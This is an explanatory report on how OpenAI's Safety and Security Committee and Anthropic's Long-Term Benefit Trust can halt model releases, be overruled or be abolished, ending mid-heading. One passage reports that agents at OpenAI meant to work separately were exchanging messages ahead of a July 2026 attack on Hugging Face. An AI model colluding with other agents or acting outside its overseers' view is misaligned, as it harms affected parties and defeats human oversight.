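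The change also gave the committee power over releases, though perhaps not sole power. OpenAI wrote in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and could delay them. That wording leaves unclear whether the committee could delay a launch if the rest of the board objected. The board defined the committee's powers in a written consent dated September 15, 2024. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, was still asking the company to publish that document.

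The restructuring of October 2025 gave the committee's powers stronger and more public backing. OpenAI had first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise nonprofits, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control and set conditions for allowing the deal. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions. The campaign still considered the deal contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it substantially better than the original proposal.

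### What OpenAI promised the two states

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, contains OpenAI's terms with California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced nearly the same commitments a day later in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025).

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What the terms leave open |
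| --- | --- | --- |
| Halting releases | The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release that the company's own thresholds would allow | Whether it can halt training or withdraw a model already in use |
| Approval | A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | Which actions count |
| Directors' duties | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission | Which decisions are about safety and security |
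| Control | The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them while it holds a special class of stock | The Foundation's board may give up the stock |
| Overlap | The committee's chair and at least one other Foundation director stay off the company's board | Everyone else may sit on both |
| Notice | California hears in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, and at least 21 days before certain changes to the company's control or mission | The attorney general's consent isn't necessary under these notice terms |
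| Duration | The California memorandum has no end date, and ending it takes both parties' written consent | It has no separate procedure for amendments |

The committee can therefore act on dangers that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves out. For example, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, so it has no threshold that would block a model that is very good at manipulating people, but the committee could still halt the model's release.

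Whether the committee could halt a training run is less clear. California's memorandum gives it oversight of model "development and deployment," and a dangerous training run is clearly part of development. But the memorandum expressly lets it halt only releases. The memorandum also ties the approval right to the committee's practice before the restructuring, which OpenAI hasn't described in any detail. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing the contract.

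The Foundation controls the company through separate shares, called Class N stock, which give it the right to choose the directors, rather than through the size of its investment. The Foundation received about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create most new kinds of shares that can vote on directors. The memorandum describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole" but doesn't use that word for its power to remove them, so other stockholders might also have some power to remove directors, though the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

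### How OpenAI decides on a release

A decision on a major new model goes through roughly these steps:

1. OpenAI's staff test the model for the dangerous capabilities listed in the safety framework.
2. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation.
3. Altman or a designated stand-in decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
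4. The company's leaders brief the Safety and Security Committee on the test results, and the committee can ask for more information.
5. The committee can let the release go ahead, require further safeguards or halt it.

The third and fourth steps may happen in either order. Neither the memorandum nor OpenAI's 2024 announcement sets a minimum time between the briefing and the release, so the committee could receive hundreds of pages of results just one day before the planned release.

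Management gains by briefing the committee late if the company can release a model unless members object. If the company needs their approval, members who run out of time can withhold it. The "effective approval right" suggests that the company does need approval, but Kolter described the power more modestly after the restructuring. "We can request delays of model releases until certain conditions are met," he said in an interview carried by the news agency UNB.

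OpenAI promised to brief the committee on "major" releases, and presumably decides which releases are major. It decided to release GPT-4.1 without a system card, and a similar decision could keep a model from reaching the committee.

The steps involving the Safety Advisory Group also rest on a voluntary document, the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework no longer tracks. But according to the campaign Not For Private Gain, it doesn't make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards, and it applies largely to models that OpenAI releases to outsiders. The campaign also noted in September that the Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, still didn't mention the Safety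 and Security Committee's right to halt a release that met the thresholds.

### What the committee sees, and when

Kolter, the committee's chair, can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, plus anything else it tells them about safety and security. This is valuable because he can hear commercial plans and safety concerns discussed together. But he is entitled only to information that reaches the board. If managers don't tell the directors about a failed test, this entitlement doesn't require them to tell him.

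OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with safety staff and regular reports on its technical assessments and on how models behave after release. None of these commitments specifies which events managers must report immediately.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed the risk of that omission. OpenAI employees had noticed in May that agents meant to work separately were exchanging messages, but didn't understand the significance. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Not For Private Gain could not determine whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. The models were in testing, so a committee that mainly hears about models before a launch might have learned of the problem only after the attack. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

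Outsiders can seldom tell what the committee did with the information it received. When OpenAI explained in September why it considered Astra's safeguards good enough for release, it didn't mention the committee. After the restructuring, Kolter declined to tell an interviewer whether the committee had ever used its power. He didn't answer until May 2026, when he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two delays.

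Employees can alert the committee to things that managers leave out, but only if they feel safe doing so. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed later in 2026, addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee and two other bodies. They wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also said they had followed the company's working norms and denied being the source of a leak. This is one side of an employment dispute, but two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and committee members would want to hear from people in that position while they still worked at OpenAI.

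### Who appoints the members?

The memorandum doesn't require outsiders to choose the committee. The committee's members are Foundation directors, and the Foundation's board can presumably replace them. Only the chair is required to stay off the company's board, so the memorandum wouldn't prevent Altman from rejoining the committee as an ordinary member.

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the final terms were stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she worries about the directors who sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, for whom "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

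The terms require that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two directors serve only the Foundation. Kolter was the only one until September 2026, when the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who led that work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. But the Foundation's announcement says that he joined its board and the Safety and Security Committee, and that he would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

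Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's version of the requirement. California's version calls for one "current" Foundation director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board. If that means someone who was already a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum, a newcomer like Christiano wouldn't count. Either way, the appointment serves the clause's purpose, probably better than moving an existing director off the company's board would have, because Christiano knows the technical subject.

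Christiano also seems unlikely to reassure people for the company's sake. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term." He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge the company by results they could verify.

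Kolter and Christiano, the two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board, still can't outvote the other committee members. In 2025, Kolter's three colleagues on the committee also sat on the company's board. If they are still members, he and Christiano need the support of at least one of them to win a vote. On the Foundation's full board, the two are a much smaller minority. In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Not For Private Gain objects that the new directors run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

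Directors who serve on both boards must also take annual training on their separate duties. The company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers give the training. It may help directors recognize a conflict, but it can't remove one.

The strongest answer to Aprill is the rule that directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. Unlike directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, they can't lawfully weigh a dangerous release against the profits it would bring. The rule applies to the company's board as well as the committee, so a director who sits on both boards must apply the same standard on each.

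But a director who wants to approve a release could sincerely argue that it serves OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, because a delay would help a less careful rival get there first. People who stand to gain from a release may find that argument more convincing than they otherwise would. Aprill worries that the rule against considering profits can't stop them from affecting directors' judgment.

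### Who pays for its work?

The company must give the Foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. If followed, these terms protect the committee from budget cuts that could disable it.

The OpenAI Foundation doesn't appear to have given the committee much support. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI, although it had hired people to run its grant programs. The Foundation also had no chief executive. The committee's members serve part-time, so without their own staff they would have to rely on tests and explanations from the employees whose work they are checking.

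Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety," while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization." That division is reasonable for research, since the Foundation doesn't need its own laboratory, but not for oversight. Even three or four specialists working only for the committee could read the raw test results and tell its members which questions to ask.

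The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company's success. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion, far more than it could hope to raise any other way. A director who serves only the Foundation has no duty to the company's investors, but would still know that halting an important model could reduce the money available for curing diseases or helping workers. The mission-only rule for the company's directors and committee doesn't remove this incentive to avoid a halt.

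### Who can abolish it?

The Foundation's directors can normally dissolve the committee by resolution under the general Delaware rule. Altman is a director and could vote on it.

Dissolving the committee might break OpenAI's agreement with California. The memorandum says the committee "has and will continue to have" its authority to require safety measures, which sounds like a lasting promise. But the next sentence requires the Foundation to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to that authority. OpenAI could argue that a duty to give notice implies a right to make changes. The attorney general could reply that notice lets the state defend the promise, and that abolishing the committee goes beyond changing its authority. The attorney general's argument seems stronger, but a court would have to decide.

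The notice clause is also weaker than the one protecting the Foundation's control of the company. Before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for its Class N stock, the Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice. The notice doesn't count until it includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense. Changes to the committee aren't on that list. The memorandum requires advance notice of them but doesn't specify how much.

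The Foundation's directors would probably find it easier to replace the committee than to abolish it. The rule that directors may consider only the mission also covers "any successor committee," so the memorandum allows for one. The directors could move the committee's work to a new group with friendlier members and similar formal responsibilities. If the same rules applied to the new group, its chair would have to be Kolter or another Foundation-only director, but the directors could choose everyone else.

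The Foundation could also give up its Class N stock, which would leave the committee intact but weaken the Foundation itself. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board can make that decision. If giving up the stock amounted to a change of control, the attorney general would have three weeks to review the plan and seek a court order.

### Who can enforce its decisions?

If the committee halted a release and the company went ahead anyway, the Foundation would normally have to enforce the approval contract, which is between it and the company. The Foundation could also remove the company's directors. Unless the contract or the unpublished written consent lets the committee act alone, either step would need the support of the Foundation's board. Most of that board's members are also directors of the company, so they would be voting on whether to sue the company they direct or remove themselves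 from its board.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" when the deal was announced. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter later testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority, so it has influenced releases without having to enforce anything. This partly answers Weissman's criticism, but the committee hasn't publicly faced the harder case, in which Altman and most of the shared directors refuse to wait.

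The attorney general can intervene from outside OpenAI. California's memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI has accepted that court's jurisdiction. But the commercial company isn't itself a party to the agreement, which is with the nonprofit Foundation, so the attorney general might have to ask a judge to make the Foundation use its powers over the company. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating business signed for the Foundation, which suggests the two work closely together.

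The memorandum applies only to its parties, so employees and members of the public probably can't sue under it. Delaware's attorney general has a separate basis for acting, because state law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. Her office considers OpenAI's beneficiaries to be "all of humanity."

Either state would first need to know that something had gone wrong. California can meet members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year and senior people from the company every quarter. The memorandum doesn't provide for regular meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, whose members would be the first to know if the company had ignored them. OpenAI must also publish a report at least once a year on progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to list every time the committee delayed a release or required a safeguard, but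 the memorandum doesn't require that much detail. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to disclose so little.

### Would a stock-market listing change the terms?

Investors may like the committee's independence less than the attorneys general do. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, use the term "mission guardians" for self-appointed people who can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. They describe OpenAI's guardians as "fully insulated" because investors cannot remove them. In their view, guardians may do too little to restrain a company, as Aprill fears, or too much, which could harm investors and even the mission they are supposed to protect.

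Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks this could become a problem when OpenAI sells shares to the public. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the directors are no more constrained than those who dismissed Altman in 2023. He doesn't expect the current directors to do anything drastic, but says long-term investors also have to consider their successors. If the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement.

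There is no public sign that OpenAI has done so. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to the company's charter since the restructuring and no action that would have required 21 days' notice. In November, Stokel-Walker still described the original terms as in force. The only visible change in 2026 was Christiano's appointment, which made the committee somewhat more independent. However, OpenAI meets regularly with the attorneys general in private, so it could raise the subject long before outsiders heard about it.

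OpenAI would need California's agreement to cancel the memorandum, and the attorney general would have little reason to give up the committee's powers without something in return. A smaller change might be easier to negotiate. For example, a narrower definition of "safety and security" could make the approval right more predictable for investors. The new definition could limit the committee more than it appeared to, because the same phrase determines when directors must ignore profits.

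A listing could also make the existing terms easier to check. Anthropic disclosed a great deal about who controls it in its prospectus, and OpenAI would have to tell its own investors what rights the Foundation has. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. If OpenAI published the contract in its filing, outsiders could see whether the company needs the committee's approval before a release or only has to wait for an objection.

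## Can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust be overruled or ended?

Public stockholders almost certainly can't overrule or end Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust on their own. The founders and employees may be able to do it together, and the trustees could also consent to it. Anthropic's prospectus showed who holds which votes. But the trust agreement, which probably contains the terms for ending the trust, wasn't public in early October 2026, a few weeks before the company filed to list its shares.

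### The 2023 design

Anthropic's 2021 investment documents provided for an outside check, a Long-Term Benefit Committee that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic looked for weaknesses in the design and for suitable people, and by 2023 it had turned the committee into a trust.

Directors normally answer only to stockholders, because nobody else can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allowed its directors to consider the public's interests but gave them no personal incentive to do so. The company therefore created the trust as what it called "a different kind of stockholder." Five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic would hold a special class of shares, Class T, and use it to elect directors. The trust is a Delaware purpose trust, and its purpose is the one stated in Anthropic's charter.

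The trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company raised set amounts of money, according to Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design it. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. It phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure and thought that a young company often works best with few overseers. Anthropic also gave its newer investors a director of their own.

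Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research organization; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in 2026. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. The short terms make it easy for the other trustees to drop a trustee, whether for neglecting the job or for objecting too often.

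### Three ways to change the trust

The 2023 terms provided three routes for important changes to the trust or its rights:

1. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
2. The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
3. A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

Without the time limit on agreements between trustees and directors, the trustees, once they could choose most of the directors, could have elected people who would help them rewrite their own powers.

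The stockholders' route is the only one that could end the trust without the trustees' consent, but neither Anthropic nor Morley and colleagues said what percentage of the votes it required. If 60% were enough, a few large investors might have been able to end the trust together. If it took 90%, almost any sizable group of stockholders could have blocked them.

The charter doesn't seem to give the missing number either. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the charter, the trust agreement and the other main contracts all used the same three routes. But loops, who examined the charter as it stood in early October 2026, found no clause that let stockholders override the trust. Anthropic may have removed the override from the charter after 2023, or the charter may have relied on terms in the trust agreement. Either way, the charter alone didn't show how secure the trust was.

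### A slow start

The trustees were slow to make appointments. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and that spring the trust had replaced neither of them. It also hadn't filled an empty seat on Anthropic's board. Defenders pointed out that the dates in the plan marked when the trustees gained the right to elect a director, not when they had to use it. But while the trustees waited, directors chosen by others ran the company.

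Critics questioned whether the trust had any real power. They didn't know how large a majority could override it, or how many votes Amazon, Google and other big investors held. They also worried about a clause that let some groups of stockholders go to court to enforce the trust. An outside adviser later told one critic that this was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, though the critic hadn't verified this. He also came to think the threshold for overriding the trust was probably reasonable, but he still couldn't work out who owned enough shares to reach it. He asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement.

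Anthropic has since announced the appointment of the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led California's working group on frontier AI, to the trust. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported in October 2026 that the physicist Christopher Stubbs was joining Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." These trustees could probably recognize a badly run company, but they may find it harder than Christiano would have to tell whether Anthropic's technical staff have tested a model properly.

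### Five classes of shares

*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, August 2026) reported that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes to help protect them from outside stockholders' pressure. The prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26 describes the resulting structure.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share in profits |
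| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company controlled by seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors | No |

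The number of votes attached to the founders' single Class F share rises with the number of Class A votes. If the Class A shares had 10 billion votes between them, the founders' share would have about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issued another 5 billion Class A shares, the founders' share would have about 15.06 billion. The company can raise any amount of money by selling stock without weakening the founders' control. The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting certain stock options, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They can vote those shares individually.

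The seven founders have one vote each on how to use the Class F share. Any four of them can normally decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, so Dario Amodei doesn't control the share alone. Some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If the founders can't agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, which leaves the decision to the other stockholders. For example, if one founder had left and the other six split evenly on a proposal that 60% of the Class A votes favored, 60% of the Class F votes would also favor it, and it would pass.

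The new structure partly addresses critics' earlier worry about large investors. According to Mowshowitz, Google and Amazon receive Class N shares, so they have no general vote to use against the trust. But investors have lost the seat that Anthropic reserved for them in 2023, and the founders' 50.1% now lets them elect every director the trust doesn't choose.

### Who chooses the seventh director?

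Accounts of the filing differ on how many directors the trust can choose freely. In September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported, based on a draft, that Class F and Class A together would elect three directors: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and someone the company hadn't yet named. The trust would elect the other four. On another reading, the trust can freely choose only three, and the seventh director needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

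The cover of the October filing doesn't resolve this. Under its wording, the Class T directors make up a majority of the authorized board, and the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove them. That could mean either an unrestricted right over all four seats or a requirement that someone else consent to one of them. Mowshowitz, who read the October filing closely, also wrote that one of the trust's seats was "trickier" than the rest. His comment supports the idea of a special condition, and he used a later document than The Straits Times did. The trust can therefore count on three seats, but it may not fully control the fourth.

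The nominating committee could be a serious obstacle to the Trust. KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair, is on the committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose or recommend nominees, but it exempts "controlled companies," where one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the founders' share of the votes.

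One part of the filing clearly helps the trust by requiring Class T directors to form a majority of the authorized seats. The founders therefore couldn't outnumber them just by enlarging the board. If the board grew from seven seats to nine, the trust would be entitled to five instead of four.

### A contested vote

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model and Dario Amodei wants to release it in two weeks. The trustees think the model could help someone build a biological weapon and want a three-month delay. They can't order a delay themselves, so a director asks the board to order one. Both Amodeis and the third director elected by the stockholders oppose it.

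#### If the trust freely chooses four directors

The delay passes by four votes to three if all the trust's directors support it. Four directors are normally a quorum, so the other three couldn't block the vote by staying away.

Suppose that one of the four sides with Amodei, and the delay fails by four votes to three. The trustees can remove that director, elect a replacement and have the board vote again. They would have to find a qualified person within two weeks, and they couldn't tell that person how to vote. Directors elected by the trust owe the company the same duties as the others, so the replacement would have to study the evidence and might agree with Amodei too. The trustees would still have a good chance of winning, since they could look for someone who took this kind of danger seriously.

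#### If the nominating committee must approve the seventh director

The trust's other three directors support the delay and the three elected by stockholders oppose it, so the seventh director has the deciding vote. The founders and the trust both found this person acceptable, so neither can be sure how that director will vote. If the seventh director sides with Amodei, the trustees might be able to remove the director, but they would need the committee's consent to fill the seat.

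The committee could reject their candidates. The vote would then be tied at three to three, and a tied motion fails. The trust's three directors couldn't hold a meeting by themselves under the usual quorum rule. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, according to loops. If that rule survived, he would break a tie over his own plan.

If Anthropic needed the board's permission to release a model, a tied vote would block the release. But the company's safety policy leaves most of these decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so opponents of a release usually need a majority of the board to stop it.

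In early October 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the right to elect a majority of the company's board, but one of its four seats was empty. The three directors it had elected were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The other three were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If the board split evenly, Dario Amodei could break the tie.

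### Who can overrule the trust now?

The founders' votes alone don't clearly support Mowshowitz's claim that the founders and employees can overrule the trust. The founders have 50.1% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary stockholder vote. But changing the charter to weaken the trust would normally also require the support of four of the seven directors, if all attended, and the trust's approval in a class vote.

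How easily the founders could get four directors' votes depends on who chooses the seventh director. If the trust freely chooses four directors, the founders need to win over one of them before they can propose anything. If the seventh director is a compromise choice, that person could give the founders their fourth vote, leaving the trust's class vote as its only protection against the amendment.

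The founders and employees could therefore overrule the trust without its consent only if the terms of the Class T stock or the trust agreement already allowed it. For example, the stock's terms could provide that the trust's rights end if the holders of Class F and Class E vote to end them. Such a vote wouldn't legally count as an amendment, because the stock would have carried that condition from the start.

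Mowshowitz is probably right that such a route exists. Employees already receive ordinary shares, so it would be odd to create a separate class for them, with no right to profits, unless their votes mattered for something unusual. Class E also expires when the founders' share does, which suggests that Anthropic meant the two to work together. And the company has favored some kind of failsafe since 2023. But the filing's cover doesn't list the "limited matters" on which employees vote, and Mowshowitz's summary omits the size of the employee majority that the founders would need.

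If the trust agreement also keeps the old stockholder supermajority provision, the founders could block any attempt to use it, as long as their special share counts in that vote. If the threshold were 80%, for example, all the Class A holders together would fall short with 49.9% of the vote. To end the trust, the founders would need about 60% of the Class A votes in addition to their own. In practice, only the trustees could end the trust over the founders' objections. Some legal scholars think investors should be able to remove people in the trustees' position, but Anthropic's public investors would have to persuade the founders first.

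#### Would employees protect the trust?

The employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, according to Mowshowitz. This gives the most influence to employees who have agreed to give away much of their wealth, and who may care more than most about what the company does to the world. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares.

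But the Class E holders all work for a company the founders run. If the trust's directors tried to dismiss Dario Amodei, many employees might side with him, as OpenAI's employees did with Altman in 2023. Employees would be more likely to protect the trust in a dispute over a dangerous model, especially if they had tested it themselves and shared the trustees' fears. A staff vote is therefore a better check on founders who abandon their stated values than on popular founders who insist they are keeping them.

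The founders also have to agree among themselves. If overruling the trust requires more than a simple majority of the founders, a few of them could block it. That would be a meaningful protection if they disagreed about safety, but the seven left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed united since.

### What happens when the special shares end?

The founders' share could last a long time. A founder loses their place in the group by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed for "cause," according to The Straits Times. The share begins to expire when two or fewer founders or their successors remain, so a successor may be able to preserve it after a founder leaves.

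Libnanews reports that, under the final prospectus, a 450-day transition begins once the number of eligible founders has stayed below three for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then takes back the share without paying for it, about a year and a half after the number fell below three. Dissolving the founders' company could also end the arrangement.

The table shows who would choose the directors in each situation. The outcomes without Class T assume that its seats would go to a general stockholder vote.

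| | The trust still has Class T | Class T no longer exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The founders still have Class F | The trust elects a majority, subject to any condition on the seventh seat, and the founders' votes decide the rest | The founders' votes decide every seat |
| Class F no longer exists | The trust elects a majority, and Class A stockholders elect the rest | Class A stockholders elect everyone |

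The trust would probably be strongest after the founders' share had expired. It would keep its right to elect directors. Class E would also have expired, so the founders and employees could no longer combine their special votes against the trust. A nominating committee would also be less likely to answer to the founders. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic then. The trust might still be vulnerable to a supermajority of the remaining stockholders, depending on the trust agreement.

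If Class T ended first, Anthropic would be a founder-controlled public benefit corporation. The founders could replace any director who objected to a release, and no outsider would have a special right to choose a successor. The directors would still have to balance profit against the public interest, but the people running the company would elect them.

If both classes ended, ordinary stockholders would control the board. KSL.com reports that the filing provides for a staggered board once the founders' share is gone, so only some directors would face election each year. An investor who wanted a less cautious company would need to win more than one annual election to take over, but so would an investor who wanted to replace careless directors.

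### From choosing directors to stopping a model

Even a trust that securely held four board seats would have no direct authority over a model. In 2023 Anthropic said it didn't expect the trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, but to make sure that the company's leaders had good reasons to test future models carefully and protect them from theft by foreign governments, even if a competitor released a model first as a result. Trustees can do that over several years by electing directors who will reward a cautious chief executive and replace a reckless one, but this is a slow way to respond to an imminent release.

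A majority of Anthropic's board could create a faster way to stop a release. Under Delaware law, four directors could vote to let the board's existing safety and risk committee delay releases. The trustees could look for board candidates who support the idea. But a later majority could take the power back just as easily, and unlike OpenAI's committee, Anthropic's isn't backed by an agreement with a state attorney general.

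Anthropic's safety policy already gives the trustees a limited role. Since the company dropped its earlier promise to pause, the policy has required their approval for any Risk Report that relies heavily on competitors' risks to justify going ahead. If the trustees rejected a report because they thought it exaggerated how careless Anthropic's rivals were, the company would break its own policy by going ahead on the strength of that report. But the board could remove the approval requirement after consulting the trustees, even if they objected. Four directors loyal to the trustees could block the change, but if there were only three, they would need the seventh director to vote with them.

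## Has any safety board used its power to stop a company?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has formally requested two delays and met no resistance, according to its chair, Zico Kolter. This is the clearest case of a safety board using its power to halt work at a leading AI company. OpenAI's managers appear to have ordered its larger halts in 2026, and they kept the committee informed about at least some of them. The most drastic step any such board has taken was to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was reinstated within five days.

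### The test in India

In 2021, years before Kolter's committee existed, Microsoft and OpenAI set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds OpenAI's models into products such as the Bing search engine, so a new model could reach the public through either company. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment." They had already used the process for several advanced models, including GPT-4.

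GPT-4 seems to have reached some of its first users without that review. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. They reported that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without the joint board's clearance.

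Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft could have run an unreviewed test in 2022 and still reviewed the model before its general release in March 2023. Microsoft's staff may also have thought the test was too small to count as a release. But the people in India were ordinary users who didn't know they were trying a new model, and a test inside Bing seems to fit Microsoft's phrase "downstream deployment."

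If the report is right, Microsoft used its control of Bing to release the model without waiting for the joint board, so it didn't need to overrule the board or persuade it that the model was safe. A safety board that relies on a company to submit its models can't stop one that the company never submits. A company could close this gap by making its systems require the board's approval before they serve a new model to customers.

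### November 17 to 22, 2023

The directors who dismissed Altman had much more authority than the joint board. They ran the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business and, according to Time, had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Their board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Four votes were enough to remove the chief executive, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote.

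On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted Altman out. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chair, and he quit the same day. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

By Saturday investors were pressing the board to take Altman back. Employees had a financial reason to want him back, because his dismissal put in doubt a share sale that OpenAI had been arranging for them. They would have sold some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the board had acted because of a breakdown in communication with Altman, not because of wrongdoing or OpenAI's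 safety practices.

Altman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The directors hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief executive. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees joined the threat, by Gioino's count. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs, and demanded that the directors reinstate both men and then resign. Sutskever also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in Altman's dismissal.

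The board gave way late on Tuesday, November 21, Pacific time, and agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors who kept his seat. The departing directors got Altman to accept an outside investigation and to return without his board seat, which he regained in March 2024.

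#### Why a valid vote failed

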